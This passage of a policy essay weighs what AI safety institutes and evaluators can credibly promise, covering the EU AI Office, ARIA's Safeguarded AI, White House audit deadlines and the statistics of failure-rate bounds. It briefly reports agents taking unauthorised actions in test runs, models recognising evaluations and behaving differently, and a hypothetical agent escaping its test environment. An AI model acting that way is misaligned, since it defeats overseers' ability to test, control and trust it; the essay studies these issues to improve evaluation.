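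On paper, the AI Office has the power that British MPs want for their institute. Its record of testing is much shorter than the institute's, because it has been enforcing the rules for only four months, which is hardly enough time for a single thorough dispute with a company. By having legal power, the Office also makes a promise that voluntary bodies don't, and it cannot say that it was only an adviser if a dangerous model reaches the European market.

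Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They wanted common methods so that results would be comparable across countries, and some members tried out joint tests on the same models. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and adopted a longer one built around measurement, evaluation and science. The institutes in London and Washington also changed their names, and all three changes came within a year of President Trump's return to office. The new names may partly reflect his administration's dislike of the word "safety", much as AI researchers in the 1990s avoided a term that their funders had come to dislike.

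### Safeguarded AI and the promise of proof

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, ran a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's founding director, the mathematician David Dalrymple, wanted mathematical guarantees that an AI system would stay within agreed limits. This was more ambitious than the work of most evaluators, who look for failures and report what they find.

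In this method, scientists first build a mathematical model of the setting where the AI will work, such as an electricity grid. They then specify exactly what must not happen, such as more than a certain number of homes losing power. Finally, a program checks each plan the AI proposes and approves it only with a proof that, according to the model, the chance of breaking the rule is below a set limit.

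Suppose a power grid is allowed at most one blackout in 10,000 years. Conventional testing would need an enormous number of trials to show that the grid meets this limit, but a proof covers every case in the model at once. However, the proof applies only to the model. If the model leaves out a kind of storm, or a technician who ignores an alarm, blackouts can still exceed the limit even though the proof is valid.

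The Human Brain Project had a similar problem, because its simulation could only be as good as the data and theory behind it. Engineers understand electricity grids far better than anyone understands the brain, so guarantees for a limited industrial use were a plausible research goal in 2024. A guarantee for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people would need a model of those people, and nobody knows how to write one. ARIA exists to fund ideas that may fail, so failure alone would not show that it had overpromised. Failure would show this if ministers had meanwhile told the public it could count on the guarantees.

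ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his post at the agency. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, the MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. She did not accuse Clifford of misusing his position, but a funder of AI safety research invites suspicion when its chair works for an AI company. Reviewers of the Human Brain Project raised a similar objection when Henry Markram sat on the boards that advised him.

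### Unearned reassurance

One criticism is that testing makes AI products look safer than anyone knows them to be. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. It overstates this, because the British institute designs its own tests and takes no fee for a favourable result, although the companies still decide what it sees.

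Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, and many other organisations made a related complaint in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate in September 2026. They welcomed the companies' recent commitments to be more open but said that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted compulsory independent audits, with the government setting the standards.

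The institute can answer that it has never certified anything. Its founding paper said it would not call any system safe, and it has reported that testers broke through every system's safeguards. This defends the scientists well but is less convincing as a defence of the ministers. When the government announced the institute's new name, it said that a "revitalised" institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake" (reprinted by the trade body ADS in *UK AI Security Institute established*). The 2023 policy paper had also said that the institute was expected to help AI become more widely adopted.

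A government that expects testing to raise confidence has assumed that the results will be reassuring, but an honest tester can't promise that. The results the institute has published so far would lower the confidence of anyone who read them closely, which suggests that the expectation hasn't corrupted its work. But most people won't read them and will hear only that a government institute has tested the product.

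### Exaggerated danger

Other critics think the danger itself has been oversold. A House of Lords committee that examined large language models in 2024 judged that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But SCL reports that the committee thought catastrophe unlikely rather than impossible, noted that there were no good early warning indicators, and called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models.

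The committee was complaining about priorities. A harsher charge is that people exaggerate the risks to win funding, as physicists and cancer campaigners exaggerated benefits. The terms of the British grant create an incentive to do so, because an institute that has to show it still needs its budget benefits from a frightening report. In the 1980s, Feigenbaum and McCorduck showed how well a threat can raise money when promises no longer do.

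The institute's record doesn't fit the charge very well. Ministers committed the first £100 million before the institute existed, so it cannot have won that money with its own findings. It has since reported large improvements in safeguards, which an organisation that profited from fear would have been tempted to play down. In its most alarming statement, the letter of November 2026, it openly admitted uncertainty. Some of what it warned about has also happened. In 2026, agents at several organisations, including the institute, did things their operators had not intended, which was a mild form of the loss of control that the 2023 press release called the most unlikely of risks.

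These incidents make it harder to argue that the institutes invented the problem, but they fell far short of catastrophe, so they do not prove the committee wrong about the extreme cases. A forecast of danger is also harder to judge than a promised cure, because if the danger never arrives, the public cannot easily tell whether the forecast was false or the precautions worked.

### The White House deadlines

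The newest promises are the four commitments in an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord had no timetable, but the companies agreed on one when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the Reuters report of the meeting, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

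| What each company undertook to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent committee of its board to meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

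These commitments differ from the older promises in who is responsible for keeping them. The US government announced the dates, but the companies must do the work, and the commitments are voluntary. If a company misses a deadline, the White House can embarrass it, but the accord contains no penalty. The last commitment is weaker still because companies only have to "aim" to hold a meeting, so they can keep it without holding one.

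The deadlines are close and the tasks are small, so the companies will probably meet most of them. In January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. This is a far better test than "minimise surprise", but it measures activity, not safety. The companies write their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors, the arrangement the Federation of American Scientists criticised in September. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

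## What an AI evaluation programme can safely promise

It is easy to check whether the companies kept their undertakings to the White House, but doing so reveals little about safety. The British promise of "peace of mind" was about safety but hard to check. A good promise would be one that outsiders can check and learn something about the risk from. The earlier megaprojects are only a partial guide to writing such a promise.

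### Where the comparison with earlier megaprojects fails

When a minister exaggerates what an AI safety institute's tests can show, the institute's scientists are in the same position as the cancer researchers who let the 1976 promise stand.

Other comparisons are weaker, because a safety programme promises that something will not happen. Suppose an institute's warnings stop nine out of ten dangerous releases. The public sees the accident caused by the tenth but not the nine that were avoided, and even experts can't be sure those nine would have happened. A cancer programme with the same success rate could point to many surviving patients.

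AI also changes much faster than the subjects of the earlier projects. The human genome was the same in 2003 as in 1990, so biologists could spend 13 years reading it. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system had weakened faster than Britain's AI Security Institute had expected seven months earlier. A test result describes one version of a model and may be out of date within months.

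Biologists also had no trouble getting DNA, whereas an institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The institute can't promise to test every important model before release, but it can promise to name those it did not get access to.

The most serious difference is the potential harm to people outside science. The Human Brain Project's failure to simulate a brain harmed none of them, but an overstatement about an AI agent's safety could injure patients if a hospital gives the agent control of its prescriptions because managers believe a government has found it safe. Medicine is a closer parallel than any of the megaprojects. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide followed.

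A failure might not reduce funding for AI safety research as a whole. Cancer research kept its money partly because people were still dying of cancer, and an AI accident would probably increase the demand for testing. But the government could give any new money to another organisation if the existing institute had told everyone not to worry.

### How much a clean result shows

Suppose an AI system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent tests. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

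(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Medical statisticians have known this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died or suffered complications.

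| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 clean tests are too few to show it. How low the bound needs to be depends on the harm. One rude answer in 1,000 might be acceptable in a shopping assistant, but one usable nerve agent recipe in 1,000 requests would not be.

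Kaur uses the same mathematics to argue against critics who regard safety tests as almost worthless. The largest of eight widely used test sets had 2,100 questions. A perfect score on that set is evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. This is good evidence against harms that occur once in 100 uses, but very weak evidence against harms that occur once in 10,000.

Large numbers of tests are practical when a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated how often language models fail at mathematical problems, using evaluations of a million runs. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate was about 5 in a million. (The 3/n rule gives 3 in a million, so the confidence level seems to have been stricter.) But an expert might need an hour to decide whether an answer would help someone build a biological weapon. At that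 rate, marking 300,000 answers would take one person more than 150 years.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes how testers can sometimes get a tighter upper bound on the failure rate from fewer tests, in one case by combining testing with mathematical proof. If a proof rules out failure for 99 percent of uses, testers need to sample only the remaining 1 percent. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 within that part is 1 in 100,000 overall, so 3,000 tests without a failure can support a bound that would otherwise need 300,000. Nobody has such a proof for a general-purpose assistant, for the same reason that Safeguarded AI's guarantees could not cover one.

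Another way is to divide a rare disaster into stages, an older idea that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies to AI agents. To attack an outside company during a test, for example, an agent might first have to escape from its test environment. Testers could run 300 tests of the escape and 300 more that start with the agent already outside. If no escape or attack occurs in any of them, the estimated chance of each stage is at most 1 in 100, and the chance of both is at most 1 in 10,000. Reaching that bound directly would take 30,000 tests. Confidence in the combined bound is about 90 percent instead of 95, because the bound for either stage could be wrong. The calculation fails if the agent can find a route that skips a stage.

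### When the bound is wrong

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system behaves the same way in both.

Test writers often produce many questions by rewording a few, so the questions are not independent. Under Kaur's correction, 300 questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, count as only about 158 independent questions. The bound then almost doubles, to roughly 1.9 percent. Kaur also warns that 100 variations of an attack count as a single test if the expert trying them learns from each one.

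A mismatch between tests and real use can do much more damage. Imagine that a system passes 300,000 tests in English, so it seems likely to fail at most 10 times in a million uses. If 5 percent of those uses are in another language, in which it fails 10 percent of the time, it will fail 5,000 times. More tests in English would never reveal the problem. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 requests from real users and found that the test questions were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests were mostly ordinary, though, so the test questions may still resemble what attackers write.

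Attackers can also try many times. If a system gives a dangerous answer to 1 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that testers who ask each question once or a few times underestimate this risk. About 5.5 percent of answers were failures even when the setting that controls randomness was zero.

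The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. NAAIMES, the international network of institutes, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a model's behaviour may shift when something in its input suggests an evaluation, and that the model may notice without saying so. If a model behaves well only during tests, another 300,000 tests would only add evidence about its behaviour during tests.

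Monitoring AI systems after release could help with this, but the methods are still immature. NIST (2026) held three workshops on such monitoring and reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking.

Finally, testers have to notice the failures. In the British institute's July incident, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, 36 independent runs have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. A small test is therefore enough to reveal a common problem if somebody is watching, but the institute began live monitoring of its tests only after the incident.

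### A promise that outsiders can check

Consider a promise to "ensure that advanced AI is safe". It has no date and doesn't say which systems or harms it covers. It also makes the tester responsible for what companies and their customers do. A national institute could promise this instead:

> During 2027, the institute will run at least 3,000 independent tests on each new model that a company on its published list provides at least 30 days before release. The tests will measure how often the model gives usable help with the types of cyberattack listed in a plan that the institute will publish by 31 January. Within 30 days of each release, the institute will publish the number of tests and failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and the main kinds of use it did not test, but it will not certify any model as safe. It will name any listed company that releases a model without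 providing it in time.

The institute can keep this promise even if every model does badly or a company refuses to cooperate. If experts need an hour to mark each answer, marking 3,000 answers would take one person about a year and a half, so a team of 20 could finish within the 30 days. Finding no failures would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 under the test conditions.

The promise still needs to be tied to an action. The AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its French counterpart's advice that evaluators with limited resources should first decide which results would change the next step. A minister could promise to tell Parliament within 14 days what the government will do about any model with an upper bound on its failure rate above 1 percent, which would take at least 21 failures in 3,000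 tests. This would make someone with the authority to act responsible for doing so.

Even this version has a serious weakness, because the institute could keep its promise every year while the real danger came from something other than cyberattacks, just as the Human Brain Project could meet its indicators without simulating a brain. Publishing what the tests left out makes the gap harder to overlook but doesn't close it.

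### Whether modest promises would raise enough money

A promise of 3,000 tests and an upper bound is unlikely to excite voters. Defenders of the War on Cancer and of DARPA's computing programme doubted that modest promises would have won funding for either. In AI, urgency is a further objection to modest promises. If advanced systems could do catastrophic harm within a few years, it may seem foolish to accept a small budget now to protect an institute's reputation in 2040.

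This worry is reasonable, and the earlier cases can't settle it, because nobody knows how much money more modest promises would have raised. But an evaluator needs its credibility immediately. When it tells a minister that a model is too dangerous to release, the company will probably disagree, and the minister will be less likely to believe an institute that offered too much reassurance the year before. Urgency is therefore a better reason to describe the danger forcefully than to exaggerate what testing can do about it.

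The British institute gave a fairly modest account of its abilities in its letter of November 2026, which the prime minister took up. Such an account can therefore get attention, but it's too early to know whether it will also bring money.

An institute that refuses to call any system safe may find it harder to win legal authority, because it gives Parliament less reason to let it block systems. However, the EU gave its AI Office the right to demand access to models before the office had any record of testing them. The case for that power was based on what inspectors need to see, and required no large claims about what inspection would achieve.

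### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard is a fixed measure of success. John Bailar could use the national death rate, whereas the Human Brain Project's revised indicators showed little about its original promise. A fixed measure lets people see when a promise has been broken, but it doesn't guarantee a good reputation, as ICOT's bad press showed.

AI evaluators can't use the same test for decades, because developers may train new models on the published questions and the best models may all eventually get nearly perfect scores. Canada's AI safety institute suggests keeping a large proportion of the questions private, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry (ISED). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the American standards agency has started testing models on data they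 have not seen before. When an institute replaces a test, it can run the old and new versions on the same models to show how much of a change in scores comes from the test itself.

Evaluators can also choose their measures before each test. NAAIMES considers preregistration best practice, which means writing and approving the experiments and a draft report before starting work with the model. This makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results. Kaur also recommends preregistration, citing its use in drug trials.

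The evidence for publicly reporting changed goals is weaker, but doing so requires almost no resources. NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust a test to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An institute could likewise publish each new goal next to the one it replaces. The Graphene Flagship admitted to missing some of its targets and kept its funding, though one project is weak evidence. If the British government had published its old and new priorities side by side in 2025, readers could have seen immediately that bias and discrimination were no longer among the examples.

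Outside review has a mixed record. It improved the plan for the Human Genome Project, but the Human Brain Project's anonymous jury approved a promise that many neuroscientists doubted. For infrastructure projects, Flyvbjerg favours independent forecasts, and he describes a British Treasury rule that denied funding to projects that did not allow for optimism bias. He said in 2014 that it was too early to tell whether such reforms would work.

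Kaur wants independent reviewers to judge whether an AI evaluation's design can support the intended claim. They would need to see the private questions, so they should have no ties to the developers or to the ministry that funds the institute. They would also have few settled standards to apply. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

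### Safeguards that are only plausible

Funding several competing approaches makes sense when nobody knows which will work. The Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project each started with a single method, and that choice harmed both. Real World Computing tried several and did better than the Fifth Generation on citations, but it also had looser goals and came later, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

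Using several methods to evaluate AI helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two methods each miss a certain danger 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. If both miss it because the model detects that it is being tested, both will still miss it 10 percent of the time. A programme should therefore pay for different kinds of methods, such as monitoring after release as well as tests before it. Making evaluators compete for companies' business could do harm, because a company might hire the most lenient one.

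Protected dissent is the hardest safeguard to judge. Critics were right early about several of the projects, but none gave doubters a formal way to object without risking their positions. An institute could let any of its scientists attach a signed disagreement to a published evaluation, with dangerous details removed. Some objections would be self-interested, as critics of the megaprojects sometimes were, but readers could allow for that if dissenters had to declare their interests.

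The most valuable right to dissent might be the right to correct ministers in public. With it, the institute's scientists could have pointed out in 2023 that the government's own policy paper did not support a promise of "peace of mind". They might not have used it, though. Hardly any American cancer researchers questioned the 1976 target, even though they needed nobody's permission to do so.
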